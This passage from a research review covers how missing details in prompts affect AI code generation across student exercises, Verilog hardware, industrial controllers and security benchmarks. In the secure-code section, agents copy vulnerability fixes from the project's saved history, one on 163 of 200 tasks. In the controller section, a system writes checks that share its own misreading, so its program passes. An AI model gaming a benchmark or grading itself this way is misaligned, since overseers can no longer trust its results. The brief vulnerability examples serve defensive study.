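The 90% figure makes code-davinci-002 look better than it is, because students stopped as soon as it gave them a correct program. Success rates of 29% and 46% are also too high to support Lucchetti and colleagues' claim that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail". In some of the prompts that succeeded despite missing clues, the function's name supplied the missing fact or the student had written the expected answers into the prompt. The method also accounts for part of the gap, because the teachers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained.

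The graphs are more convincing because they follow the same person on the same task. On `total_bill`, most students failed at first because they hadn't mentioned rounding, then added it and passed. One student never mentioned it, and instead changed "tax" to "taxes", explained where in the list the prices were, added the multiplication by quantity, and then gave up. Other students had reached the same set of wrong answers and fixed them by mentioning the decimal places.

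Sequences with a loop succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those without one. Two-thirds of the edits inside loops only reworded or adjusted existing clues. Of the 44 sequences that escaped a loop, 13 did so by adding a new clue and 20 by adding detail to an old one.

In a larger study, *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 1,286 failed first prompts from a C programming course with more than 900 participating students. Depending on the exercise, 63–94% of these prompts didn't mention the type of value the function should return, and 34–93% didn't adequately explain what it should do. This is good evidence that beginners leave a lot out, but weaker evidence that these omissions caused the failures. The researchers coded only failed prompts, so we don't know how many successful ones also left out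 the return type. Students whose first prompts had more mistakes also needed barely more messages than the rest.

Experiments outside the classroom on prompt style and layout agree with the vocabulary test. *RealSWE* gave coding agents the same tasks in formal and casual language and found only small effects, which varied by model. *A Requirements-Aware Prompting Framework for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a University of Gothenburg thesis, added structured constraints to HumanEval and MBPP prompts and found no significant gain. Those prompts already contained the full task text and examples, so the constraints added little information.

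In an experiment by Onagh and Nayebi, a light specification template helped far less than a detailed one, which fits the same pattern. But the detailed template's advantage was no longer significant in an adjusted analysis that corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Ten kinds of added information

If missing facts are the main problem, it would help to know which facts go missing most. Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, approached this by repairing prompts that always failed. They used HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests, along with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that rely on many software libraries. The repair had four steps:

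1. Each of four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, attempted every task ten times. The team kept the 2,369 combinations of model and task in which all ten programs failed.
2. The model received its failed program and the tests' error messages, and tried again for up to five rounds. This produced a correct program in 986 cases.
3. The model then saw its failed attempts, the errors and the correct program, and rewrote the original prompt to include what had been missing.
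4. The team gave the new prompt to the same model ten times without that history. In 690 cases, at least one of the ten programs passed.

Researchers then compared the old and new prompts by hand and sorted the changes into ten kinds. The percentages refer to 627 rewritten prompts, and one prompt can contain several kinds:

| Kind of change | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Details of the algorithm | 57% | The formula that defines the Jacobsthal numbers |
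| Input and output format | 44% | The labels on a plot's axes |
| More examples | 24% | Calls in which one or both input lists are empty |
| Post-conditions (what must be true of the result) | 23% | A minus sign before the binary form of a negative number |
| Libraries and their purpose | 19% | Which library tool to use for counting letters |
| Exceptions and error messages | 12% | An error if the data cover more than one year |
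| Assertive language | 9% | "Must" instead of "should" |
| Pre-conditions (what must be true beforehand) | 7% | A backup folder that is writable and has enough space |
| Consistent names | 3% | Calling an input "target" throughout, instead of sometimes "destination" |
| Explicit conditions | 1% | Spelling out the case that "otherwise" refers to |

Changes that only affect wording are at or near the bottom of the list, which fits the results on students' vocabulary. The top item, "details of the algorithm", combines requirements with advice on how to write the program. The Jacobsthal formula is part of the requirement, because a model may be unable to determine what to compute without it. Another rewritten prompt includes advice to count a number's divisors by checking only up to its square root.

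These percentages don't measure how much each kind of information helps, because a rewritten prompt contained two kinds on average and nobody removed one to see whether the program would still pass. Also, a prompt counted as failing only if all ten programs failed, but as repaired if just one of ten passed, so a few prompts might have counted as repaired after any rewording.

The study by Zi and colleagues has a similar problem. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to label the contents of their summaries and found that longer summaries more often covered inputs, outputs, core behaviour, edge cases and implementation steps. Scores also rose with length. These details may have helped, but they all increased together, so their effects can't be separated. The researchers call for experiments that remove one kind of detail at a time.

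*RealSWE* comes closer to such an experiment. Its 381 tasks come from real software projects, and each has versions that include different information. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, while steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference. For new features, explaining the motivation raised it by up to 7 points. Only about 5% of real requests included this kind of information.

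Onagh and Nayebi also rank the parts of a specification, but their ranking doesn't isolate the effect of each part. They found that the odds of passing a hidden test were 2.80 times as high when a specification listed functional requirements, and lower when it listed acceptance criteria. In the templates they print, functional requirements appear only in the detailed one and acceptance criteria only in the light one. Comparing the two groups' average scores gives the same odds ratio, 2.80. The figure therefore shows that people with the detailed template did better, but not which part of the template was responsible.

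Midolo and colleagues also surveyed 50 practitioners from their professional network about the ten changes. Respondents commonly specified the input and output format, and 88% called this useful. They also valued extra examples, but fewer than half included them in at least a quarter of their prompts. Seven suggested adding context to the list, such as the signatures of other functions in the project. The list probably lacked this because the benchmarks ask for isolated functions. The survey covers what people do and believe, and the team has not yet tested whether following the guidelines improves their code.

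### Can the repaired prompts leak the tests?

The model in the guidelines study rewrote each prompt after reading the tests' error messages, so code generated from the new prompt may pass because the prompt repeats what the tests check. In the plotting task, the rewritten prompt specifies a horizontal axis labelled "Frequency [Hz]". No developer could have guessed that the tests required this exact text. Similarly, the original prompt for converting numbers to binary doesn't mention negative numbers. The rewritten one specifies a minus sign in front of them, although computers usually store negative numbers in a different form.

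Midolo and colleagues anticipated the objection and had two researchers check every rewritten prompt, excluding those that contained code for the solution or requirements "which could only be known by reading the tests". They also say that they meant the procedure to collect examples for study, and that developers usually have no test results when they first ask for code. But the filter can't have been very strict if the axis label passed it and became one of the paper's examples of a good improvement.

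A better defence is that the tests represent what the user wants. A user who wants a minus sign before negative binary numbers knows this without reading any test, and a complete prompt would have mentioned it. If the aim is to find out what a prompt lacked, the leak from the tests does no harm.

Missing format details probably look more common in benchmarks than they are in practice, because a test may accept only one axis label where many users would accept any sensible one. New tests written by someone who had seen only the rewritten prompts would show whether those prompts describe the task properly or just fit the old tests.

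The objection applies more strongly to *More Than a Score*, where GPT-4.1 had access to a correct solution when it wrote the most detailed prompts. Zi and colleagues made sure that no prompt contained the whole solution word for word, but a step-by-step English description can reveal almost as much.

### Agents that find the details themselves

An agent working in an existing project can look for missing details in the code, so adding them to the prompt may matter less. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3, a recent model, 2,700 times on five bug fixes from open-source Python projects. Some runs had a full specification with eight sections, including test scenarios, edge cases and success criteria, while others had only a short user story. Using only the story did not measurably change the agent's success rate, but it raised the cost of a run by 29.7%. Leaving out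 the test scenarios increased the number of steps by 20.1% at the lowest reasoning setting and by 2.1% at the highest.

These tasks were easy for the model, which solved four of the five at least 98% of the time. Detail can make more difference on harder tasks. *RealSWE* tested seven models on its 381 tasks, and their success rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points when short, realistic requests replaced the original descriptions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate, for instance, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%.

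Smékal's short version also leaves out less than its length suggests. One task is to fix a function that silently changes the number type of a dataset's coordinates. The user story still includes the requirement that the operation preserve the types, along with a suggested way to check. The agent was missing only further detail about this requirement.

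## Hardware descriptions that leave out reset, enable and other control signals

Common sense and worked examples filled many of the gaps in the software tasks. They help less with hardware, where many details are free choices that the designer has to state. A hardware description looks like a program, but it defines the components of a digital circuit and their connections. Software tools turn it into a network of logic gates for a chip. Most of the studies below use Verilog, a language that describes a circuit as a set of registers, which store bits, with rules for what each register stores next.

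A clock signal switches between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and registers usually update at the moment it rises. Other control signals decide what the update does:

- Reset returns a register to its starting value.
- Enable lets it change. While enable is off, the register keeps its contents.
- Load replaces its contents with a value from outside.

A counter with a reset and an enable needs four lines of Verilog:

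```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  if (reset)       count <= 0;
  else if (enable) count <= count + 1;
end
```

Here `posedge clk` means the moment the clock rises. The reset is synchronous, so it takes effect only at that moment. If the first line read `always @(posedge clk or posedge reset)`, the reset would be asynchronous and take effect immediately.

Suppose the clock rises every 10 nanoseconds, the count is 5 after the rise at 10, and the reset is on from 12 to 18. The asynchronous counter drops to 0 at 12 and reaches 1 when the clock rises at 20. The reset pulse has no effect on the synchronous counter, which goes to 6 at 20.

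A complete prompt also gives the polarity of the reset. An active-high reset works when the signal is 1, and an active-low reset when it is 0. A counter with the wrong polarity stays at 0 when it should be counting. The prompt should also say which signal has priority when several are active. In the code above, reset takes priority over enable because its condition comes first. Engineers build working circuits with all of these variants, so a model can't infer from general knowledge which one the user wants.

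In an example from *VERIRL* (2025), the prompt asks for a four-bit synchronous counter with an active-high reset and an enable, but doesn't say whether the reset should be synchronous or asynchronous. The tests accepted only a synchronous reset, and the first attempt, which used an asynchronous one, passed 3 of 10. The printed correction is based on the claim that a synchronous counter needs a synchronous reset. But engineers call a counter synchronous when all its bits change on the same clock edge, and such a counter can have either kind of reset.

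### A rotator with undefined codes

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VClare*, studied defects like this systematically. One of their tasks is a 100-bit rotator, a register that shifts its bits by one place and puts the bit that falls off one end back in at the other. In a four-bit version, 1000 becomes 0100 when rotated right and 0001 when rotated left. The original prompt defines the behaviour completely:

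| Load | Two-bit enable code | Contents after the clock rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Any | The new data |
| 0 | 01 | Rotated right by one bit |
| 0 | 10 | Rotated left by one bit |
| 0 | 00 or 11 | Unchanged |

In the incomplete version, the enable signal still controls whether to rotate and in which direction, but the description omits what each code means. If one code means rotate left, another means rotate right and the remaining two mean hold, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible assignments, and the user wants one of them.

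Most designers would let 00 mean "do nothing", which leaves six possible assignments. If 11 also means "do nothing", only the intended assignment and its mirror image remain. The prompt mentions a "left/right enable", and matching those words to the two bits in written order gives 10 for left, which happens to be correct. The model may also have memorized the exercise in training, because the benchmark's 156 problems come from the HDLBits collection (Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026, *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*). A company with its own codes can't count on word order or memorization to produce the right assignment. If the model uses the mirror image, every rotation goes the wrong way and the design fails, even if everything else is right.

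Zhao and colleagues used those 156 tasks, each of which asks for a single module (a self-contained block of circuitry), and 53 tasks with several modules, such as memory controllers, encryption units and parts of processors. A language model wrote three defective versions of every prompt, one incomplete, one vague and one contradictory. The researchers checked them by hand and changed any that seemed unrealistic. Two small models, DeepSeek-v4-flash and GPT-5.4-nano, then wrote the circuits. These are DeepSeek's pass@1 scores:

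| Prompt | Single module | Several modules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 81.8% | 35.8% |
| Incomplete | 50.4% | 33.8% |
| Vague | 33.7% | 35.7% |
| Contradictory | 33.5% | 33.2% |
| Average of the three defects | 39.2% | 34.2% |

On single modules, the model succeeded 38% less often with the incomplete prompts. When Akli and colleagues deleted one constraint from HumanEval prompts, models succeeded about a sixth less often. Hardware generation may be more sensitive to omissions, but the hardware deletions may also have been larger, since nobody verified that each one removed a single requirement.

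The score of 50.4% combines several kinds of omission, including resets, overflow handling and invalid inputs, so it doesn't measure the effect of missing control signals alone. It also leaves out some omissions, because the study counts prompts that lack a precise description of the behaviour as vague, and those prompts harmed results even more.

The scores for several modules barely changed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to repetition in the longer specifications, as Akli and colleagues did for contest problems, but the evidence is thin. A change of two percentage points across 53 tasks is about one task, and the model failed almost two-thirds of these tasks even with the original prompts, so its score had little room to fall.

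### Repairing the prompt or choosing among designs

Zhao and colleagues also compared ways to recover from a defective prompt. These are the pass@1 scores on the incomplete single-module prompts:

| Method | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-5.4-nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 50.4% | 41.4% |
| Blind text repair | 20.3% | 33.5% |
| Guided text repair | 44.7% | 38.1% |
| Agreement among simulated designs | 54.2% | 44.6% |
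| Agreement, with a person confirming one test case | 58.1% | 48.8% |

Both kinds of text repair made the results worse. In blind repair, the model is told that the prompt may have defects and rewrites it before designing the circuit. In guided repair, the model lists up to three suspected problems, each as a pair of statements from the prompt that seem to conflict or reveal a gap. An engineer then says which statement is right, or that the pair is irrelevant, and the model corrects the wrong statement.

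This can't work for the rotator because no sentence in the prompt contains the codes. The model may well notice that they are missing, but the engineer can only choose between existing statements, so the model has to leave the gap or invent something. Letting the model list more suspected problems didn't help either. DeepSeek scored 44.7% with one, 42.9% with two and 40.6% with three. With a longer list, it found the real defect more often but also made more wrong edits.

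Contradictions are easier to repair because the correct statement is still in the text. Guided repair raised DeepSeek's score on contradictory prompts from 33.5% to 55.6%. The contradictory rotator prompt included an added sentence that required the circuit to load new data and rotate the old contents in the same step, and only 10% of the designs passed. After an engineer confirmed that loading should replace rotating, the model deleted the false sentence, and all ten new designs passed.

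When blind repair lowered the score from 50.4% to 20.3%, the rewriting must have produced worse guesses or damaged requirements that were fine before. Invented requirements don't fully explain the drop, because a model that guesses the codes correctly half the time should be right just as often whether it writes the guess into the prompt or straight into the circuit.

The agreement method leaves the prompt alone. The model writes ten designs and a set of test inputs, a simulator runs every design on every input, and designs with identical outputs form a group. Each design *c* gets the score

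R(*c*) = *n* − Σ ℓ(*c*, *c*′)

where *n* is the number of designs, the sum runs over all of them, and ℓ is 1 if two designs differ on any test and 0 if they agree on all. Suppose five of ten rotators use the intended codes, four use the mirror image, and one rotates in neither direction. Their scores are 10 − 5 = 5, 10 − 6 = 4 and 10 − 9 = 1. The score is just the size of the group, so the method amounts to a vote.

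In the interactive version, the engineer sees the first test on which the two leading groups disagree. For the four-bit rotator, this might be a register containing 1000 with the enable code 10, for which one group produces 0001 and the other 0100. By choosing 0001, the engineer supplies the missing detail, the direction in which code 10 rotates the register, without having to write a specification. This works even if the group that rotates the other way won the vote.

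At best, this method recovers only 7.7 of the 31.4 points lost with the incomplete prompts, and some of that gain is probably unrelated to omissions. On the incomplete prompts for several modules, voting alone raised DeepSeek's score from 33.8% to 43.2%, well above the 35.8% for single designs from the original prompts. The vote must therefore also be filtering out ordinary bugs. Voting fails when most of the designs share the same wrong guess.

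Adding text to a prompt can still help if the missing rule follows from something the model knows. Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, had models derive formal rules from a prompt, translate them into plain sentences and add those sentences to the prompt. One prompt for a divider doesn't require the remainder to be smaller than the divisor or define the result when the dividend is smaller than the divisor, but both rules follow from arithmetic.

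For each of five tasks, ten designs generated from the original prompt showed four to nine different behaviours, and at most six were correct. With the added rules, the ten designs showed one to three behaviours, and five to ten were correct. On 38 tasks based on the OR1200, an open-source processor, the rules raised GPT-5.4's pass@1 from 31.6% to 45.9%. The score rose to 62.6% when a formal checker looked for inputs that made a design break a rule, and the model used those inputs to decide whether to correct the design, the prompt or the rule. The rotator's codes could not be derived this way because they are arbitrary.

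### Missing from the prompt, or stated and ignored

To find out why generated circuits fail, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code*, examined 306 faulty designs that five models had written for the 156-task benchmark. *CktFormalizer* (2026) includes a smaller set of failures from the same source. The table adds one case from Kong and colleagues:

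| Circuit | Prompt | Generated design | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block with an enable signal (Zhang and colleagues) | Doesn't say what triggers the enable | Acts as long as the signal is on, while the reference acts when it changes | Omission |
| Register (Zhang and colleagues) | Gives no starting value | Sets none, while the reference does | Omission |
| Divider (Kong and colleagues) | Never mentions a "ready" signal | Lacks the exchange of signals that the test requires | Omission |
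| Eight one-bit registers (*CktFormalizer*) | Asks for an asynchronous reset | Fails the reset test, with 44 of 436 samples wrong | Ignored |
| Serial receiver (Zhang and colleagues) | Asks for a synchronous reset, the lowest bit first, and a wait after a missing stop bit | Has an asynchronous reset, reverses the bits and never handles the missing stop bit | Ignored |
| Comparison of neighbouring bits (Zhang and colleagues) | Compares each bit with its left neighbour | Compares it with the right neighbour | Ignored |

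The eight-register design compiled, passed an automated style check and reached a physical chip layout. The problem with its reset showed up only in simulation.

Better models made fewer mistakes overall. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale produced 17 faulty designs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 89. But Zhang and colleagues found that ambiguous descriptions caused similar numbers of errors in all five models, as one would expect if the prompt lacks the necessary information. More surprisingly, they report the same pattern for details that models overlooked in long descriptions, even though the prompt included those details.

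Zhang and colleagues' classification isn't always clear-cut. One task asks for a circuit that records whenever an input bit changes from 1 to 0, until a reset clears the record. To detect this change, the circuit must store the previous input. The model's design also cleared that stored input on reset, so it could miss a change that began during the reset. The researchers blame the model's poor grasp of timing, but the prompt doesn't specify what a reset should do to the stored input, so the error arguably counts as an omission too.

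In *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows*, Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on 50 tasks. They name missing resets and unintended latches as the main causes of failure in circuits with memory. An unintended latch is a memory element created when the code gives no value for some case, so the circuit keeps the old one. They don't separate missing resets that were specified in the prompt from those that weren't.

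Missing interface details did have a clear effect. When the prompts left out the exact module name and the list of connections, none of the designs passed a syntax check. Supplying both, along with rules about which version of Verilog to use, raised the pass rate to 20%. Automatic clean-up of the code raised it to 60%, a larger gain, although the paper's advice to practitioners puts prompt precision first.

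A second model reviewing the code can't reliably catch a wrong reset either. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) gives an example in which the specification requires all sequential logic to respond to the rising clock edge, but the design has an asynchronous reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the design. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected it, but they cited a nonexistent syntax error and missed the reset.

One countermeasure is to warn the model about reset types in its standing instructions. Those printed in *VeriInteresting* (2026) tell the model to take extreme care over the type of reset and explain how to write each one. This could help when a prompt names the type, but it gives the model no basis for choosing one when the prompt doesn't.

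### Undriven outputs and interlocks in industrial controllers

Factories control their machines with programmable logic controllers, small computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a program and set outputs. The program can declare an output, such as a pump's speed, but never set it. Engineers call such an output undriven. The program still compiles, but the pump never receives the right speed.

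*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) gives a coding agent a checklist for finding these faults. The agent traces each required signal through the program to its output and checks that something sets it, that its value is up to date, and that the right command takes priority when two conditions hold at once. The checklist also covers dangerous machine states during an alarm, commands that must never be on together, and whether outputs go to a safe state after a fault or reset.

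On 65 tasks set in existing projects, the researchers compared the program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program. They first let DeepSeek-V4-Flash write the code without any checks, then added the checklist, compilation and test runs one after another:

| Result | No checks | Checklist | Plus compilation | Plus test runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program didn't build or run | 33.4% | 24.5% | 19.7% | 3.3% |
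| Output missing | 41.3% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| Wrong value | 2.1% | 9.5% | 16.6% | 24.4% |
| Correct | 23.1% | 30.3% | 43.7% | 54.1% |

The checklist reduced missing outputs only a little, perhaps because the agent that wrote the program also did the checking. Compilation helped more. The rise in wrong values doesn't mean the programs got worse, since a value can be measured only if the program runs and has an output. A program may also compute the right value but fail to make it visible where the test looks, so a missing output doesn't always mean missing behaviour.

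An oil-refinery task from the same study shows how a program can drop a stated priority. The setpoint must be 500 when the flow is low and 2500 when the flow sensor fails, and the failure takes priority if both happen. A program from Agents4PLC, a rival system, set the sensor-failure value but then overwrote it whenever the flow was also low. The first version from Tu and colleagues' agent used 2500 for both low flow and sensor failure. A test run with low flow exposed the mistake, and the agent corrected it.

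*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects generated programs to a simulated plant. Its 100 task descriptions explain what each sensor means, how quickly the machines respond and which interlocks apply (rules that block an action while it would be unsafe, such as moving an arm into an occupied space). Four practitioners checked whether the descriptions contained enough information, and the researchers revised 18 of them. Programs that fail on this benchmark therefore mostly fail to meet requirements that were stated.

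GPT-5.5 completed 84.0% of the easy cases and 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. The hard cases also involve many more signals (58 or 128 on average, depending on the type of task, compared with 8 or 9 for the easy ones), so it's not clear how much of the difference comes from sharing equipment. Of the 520 cases in which GPT-5.5's program ran but failed the task or broke a safety rule, 29.6% involved conflicting commands or a violated interlock.

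Some programs issue the right commands in the right order and still fail. In one of the paper's examples, the program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time instead of waiting until the gripper holds the part, and then raises the lift. If gripping takes longer than that, which the description allows for, the lift goes up without the part.

In another case, a sensor switches on once a receiver has taken a part from the gripper. The program waited for that sensor before opening the gripper, so the part never moved. The system that wrote the program had also written the formal properties used to check it, and these contained the same misreading, so the program passed.

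### Checking requirements signal by signal

Pass@1 gives no partial credit, and none of these studies reports how many required control behaviours each generated design lacks, broken down by signal. Some of the error-prevention methods produce records that would allow such a count.

In *Mitigating hallucinations and omissions in LLMs for invertible problems*, Cassidy, Garreau and colleagues (2025) specify circuits with tables much like the one for the rotator above. Each row gives the state of the inputs, including reset and enable, and the resulting outputs. One model turns the table into Verilog, another rebuilds the table from the Verilog alone, and the designer compares the two tables.

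They tried this with seven models on a router that passes data between the parts of a chip. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 13 of the router's units right on the first attempt. For the other models, the comparison revealed all five mismatches between the Verilog and the table that simulation had found, and three more that simulation had missed.

In three more failures, the tables matched because the designer's table had also left something out, such as the width of a signal. Comparing the tables can therefore help separate the two causes. If the tables differ, the model probably dropped or changed a stated rule, though the model that rebuilds the table can also make a mistake. If they match and the circuit still fails its test, the specification is more likely at fault. However, Cassidy and colleagues counted the results by unit, not by signal.

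Kong and colleagues have a model write a record for every signal before it writes any Verilog. The record lists the signal's clock, the type and value of its reset, and its rules in order of priority, each with an exact quotation from the prompt. An automatic check rejects rules without a supporting quotation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this step raised the share of correct designs from 64.0% to 82.0% on a benchmark of 50 tasks, and from 85.3% to 91.7% on the 156 tasks that include the rotator.

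A debugging stage then raised the results to 94.0% and 98.1%. On the 156 tasks, this stage compared each design with the reference solution, so the 98.1% is higher than a user without a reference could expect. The quotations keep the model from inventing requirements, but they can't supply a missing one. In the incomplete rotator description, for example, the model would find no sentence to quote for any of the four codes.

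*VeriLadder* (2026), a system for preparing training data, starts from existing Verilog and has a model list each output's reset value, all its conditions in order of priority, and any behaviour the code leaves undefined. A separate model then tries to rebuild the circuit from the written specification alone. When the system rewords a specification, it rejects any version that omits a critical fact. Researchers could also score a generated circuit by the fraction of these facts it satisfies.

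## Security and other requirements that users expect without stating them

Many unstated requirements are easier to infer because most users share them. Online shoppers, for example, expect the shop to keep their invoices private, and a competent programmer would do so without being told. Nobody can guess other details, such as which enable code should rotate a register to the left.

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, models reliably met unstated requirements in 41.1% of cases. None of the three tasks was code generation, but the method is still relevant because it checks requirements one by one, which few coding experiments do.

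The researchers gathered requirements from three sources:

- GPT-4o extracted them from prompts published online, including some by Anthropic and Google.
- GPT-4o listed ways each task could go wrong and proposed requirements to prevent them.
- Three small models attempted the tasks, and GPT-4o looked for requirements that their outputs had missed.

Three people then chose the requirements they considered important, which left 20 for each task. The researchers arranged these in a circle and put ten neighbouring requirements into each prompt, so each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. To check each requirement, o3-mini wrote either a Python script or a plan. The team ran the scripts, and GPT-4.1-mini applied the plans to the outputs. On a sample, the model's verdicts agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time.

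Leaving a requirement out of the prompt made the three tested models on average 22.6% less likely to meet it, and 93.1% less likely in the worst case. The strongest model, o3-mini, reliably met 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B.

These averages depend on where the requirements came from. Models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without being told to, so people had specified much that the models would have done anyway. The third source has the opposite bias because it consists of requirements that models had just failed to meet.

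Success with unstated requirements also varied more from prompt to prompt. Its standard deviation was 8.9%, over twice that for stated requirements. The prompts differed in which requirements they included, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

Model updates had a similar effect. When the researchers switched between versions within a model family, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Given the same prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that is easy to skim.

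### Choosing which requirements to state

Models meet a smaller share of requirements when the prompt states many of them, so stating everything is not a complete remedy for omissions. With one requirement in the prompt, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19, GPT-4o met an average of 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models met others less often for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. Models also miss more requirements in coding work when the list is long.

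Yang and colleagues therefore searched for the best subset to state. They describe a prompt as a list of zeros and ones, *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), where 1 means that the prompt states the requirement. The aim is to find

*r*\* = arg max *f*(*r*)

where *f*(*r*) is the average success rate over all the requirements, including those the prompt leaves out. Twenty requirements allow about a million subsets, far too many to test. The search tries a few and then favours choices that were more common in the better prompts so far.

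The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, along with a second method that rewrote the whole prompt using the same scores as feedback:

| Task | 19 requirements stated | Selected subset | Rewritten prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining code | 75.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Advising travellers | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| Describing products | 83.5% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Selecting a subset roughly halved the prompts' length, but most of its gain in accuracy came from the product descriptions. Both methods also need a check for every requirement, so they can't help with one nobody has thought of.

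### Code that works but isn't secure

Security is the best-studied unstated requirement in code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from security mistakes that programmers had made in real Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent and accepting its code with little review.

To make a task, the researchers take a project as it was just before someone fixed a vulnerability, and remove the vulnerable feature. An agent writes a request for that feature without mentioning security, and the agent under test implements the feature. The project's older tests check whether the feature works, and tests added with the fix check whether it is secure. The original vulnerable code must pass the older tests and fail the security tests, while the fixed code must pass both.

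SusVibes has 186 such tasks. The best-performing combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with the program SWE-agent, produced working code for 57% of them, but code that both worked and was secure for only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

Newer models wrote more working code without a matching gain in security. Compagna (2026), in *Is AI Coding Safe?*, tested several on an earlier, 200-task version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor editor reached 84.4% working code but only 7.8% secure code. GPT-5.4 had the highest secure score, at 17.3%. Compagna published these results for a company that sells security software, but excluded results where agents had copied the fix from the project's saved history, a correction that most benchmark runs lack. One agent had done this on 163 of the 200 tasks.

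*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent large test, gave six agents projects with the history removed. It turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Security experts reviewed the specifications to make sure they neither revealed the fix nor required the vulnerable design.

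The agents' code worked on 73.6–91.3% of the 450 tasks, but it was both working and secure on only 16.4–25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score. The results varied widely with the kind of protection needed, as these averages over the six agents show:

| Kind of weakness | Example of a protection | Working | Working and secure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory safety | Check that a list isn't empty before reading from it | 77.5% | 34.3% |
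| Path and file handling | Keep uploaded files inside their folder | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | Stop user input from running as a command | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of data | Refuse data that creates arbitrary program objects | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | Check who owns a record | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | Reject malformed input | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Restrict which addresses the server will fetch | 89.7% | 2.4% |
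| Information exposure | Leave private data out of a response | 88.2% | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order in the table to what the programmer needs to know. Checking for an empty list is part of writing a good loop, so carefully written code includes the check anyway. Deciding which data a response may reveal requires a policy that isn't in the code. This explanation fits most of the table but not code injection, where user input runs as part of the program. Only 4.9% of attempts avoided code injection, although avoiding it requires no policy from outside the code.

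These percentages don't apply to generated code in general. Both benchmarks consist of features that a programmer got wrong at least once, so they overrepresent features where mistakes are easy to make. The agents may also have seen the original faulty code in training. Security experts who reviewed 20 failed attempts per agent found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original code from memory, including its vulnerability.

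The specifications could also contribute, because an agent wrote them while looking at the vulnerable program. If a specification describes every step except the security check, the model may assume that the list is complete. The function tasks have the most detailed specifications, and GPT-5.6-Sol produced working, secure code for 20.0% of them, compared with 30.7% when it rebuilt a larger part of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent tends to recreate the original code when it can see the code around the gap. Either explanation would account for the lower rate on function tasks.

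### One missing check, from request to attack

*ABSENTIA*, a study of how to find missing access checks, includes an invoice page that requires a login but never establishes whose invoice it is showing. *ABSENTIA* (2026) takes it as an example of broken access control. A request such as "let customers log in and view an invoice" could easily lead to this code:

```python
@login_required
def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
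    invoice = Invoice.objects.get(id=invoice_id)
    return render(request, "invoice.html", {"invoice": invoice})
```

If the code looks up an invoice by its number alone, a customer whose invoice is number 1041 can change the number in the web address to 1042 and read someone else's. A test that logs in as the owner and opens the owner's invoice will still pass, so a test has to log in as a different customer to find the flaw. Looking up the invoice by both its number and its owner, with `get(id=invoice_id, customer=request.user)`, fixes it.

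Wu and colleagues' benchmark includes seven vulnerabilities that let a user reach another person's data by changing an identifier. This kind of flaw ranks first in a widely used list of security risks in programming interfaces, according to *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026). Agents made 126 attempts at the tasks built from these seven vulnerabilities. Of those attempts, 124 worked, but only 25 were also secure.

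Another of their cases shows each step from a specification that omits a security requirement to a successful attack. LocalAI runs AI models on a server and lets users install a model from an address they provide.

1. The specification describes what to do with an address that begins with `file://`. The program removes the prefix, follows any links to the real file, and reads it. Nothing in the specification limits which files it may read.
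2. GPT-5.6-Sol implemented these steps and tested them on files of its own, all inside the folder meant for models.
3. The code passed all 12 hidden tests of function.
4. The security tests then asked the server to install a "model" from `file:///etc/passwd`, which lists the server's user accounts. The server read the file and returned its contents. The code failed all 11 security tests.

The real project fixed this by adding one check that the file is still inside the models folder after the program has followed any links, but none of the six agents included that check.

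### Asking for secure code

Silence about security would matter less if a short reminder solved the problem. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, tested this with 28 small server applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. They ran every task with three prompts:

| Prompt | Security instruction |
| --- | --- |
| No reminder | None |
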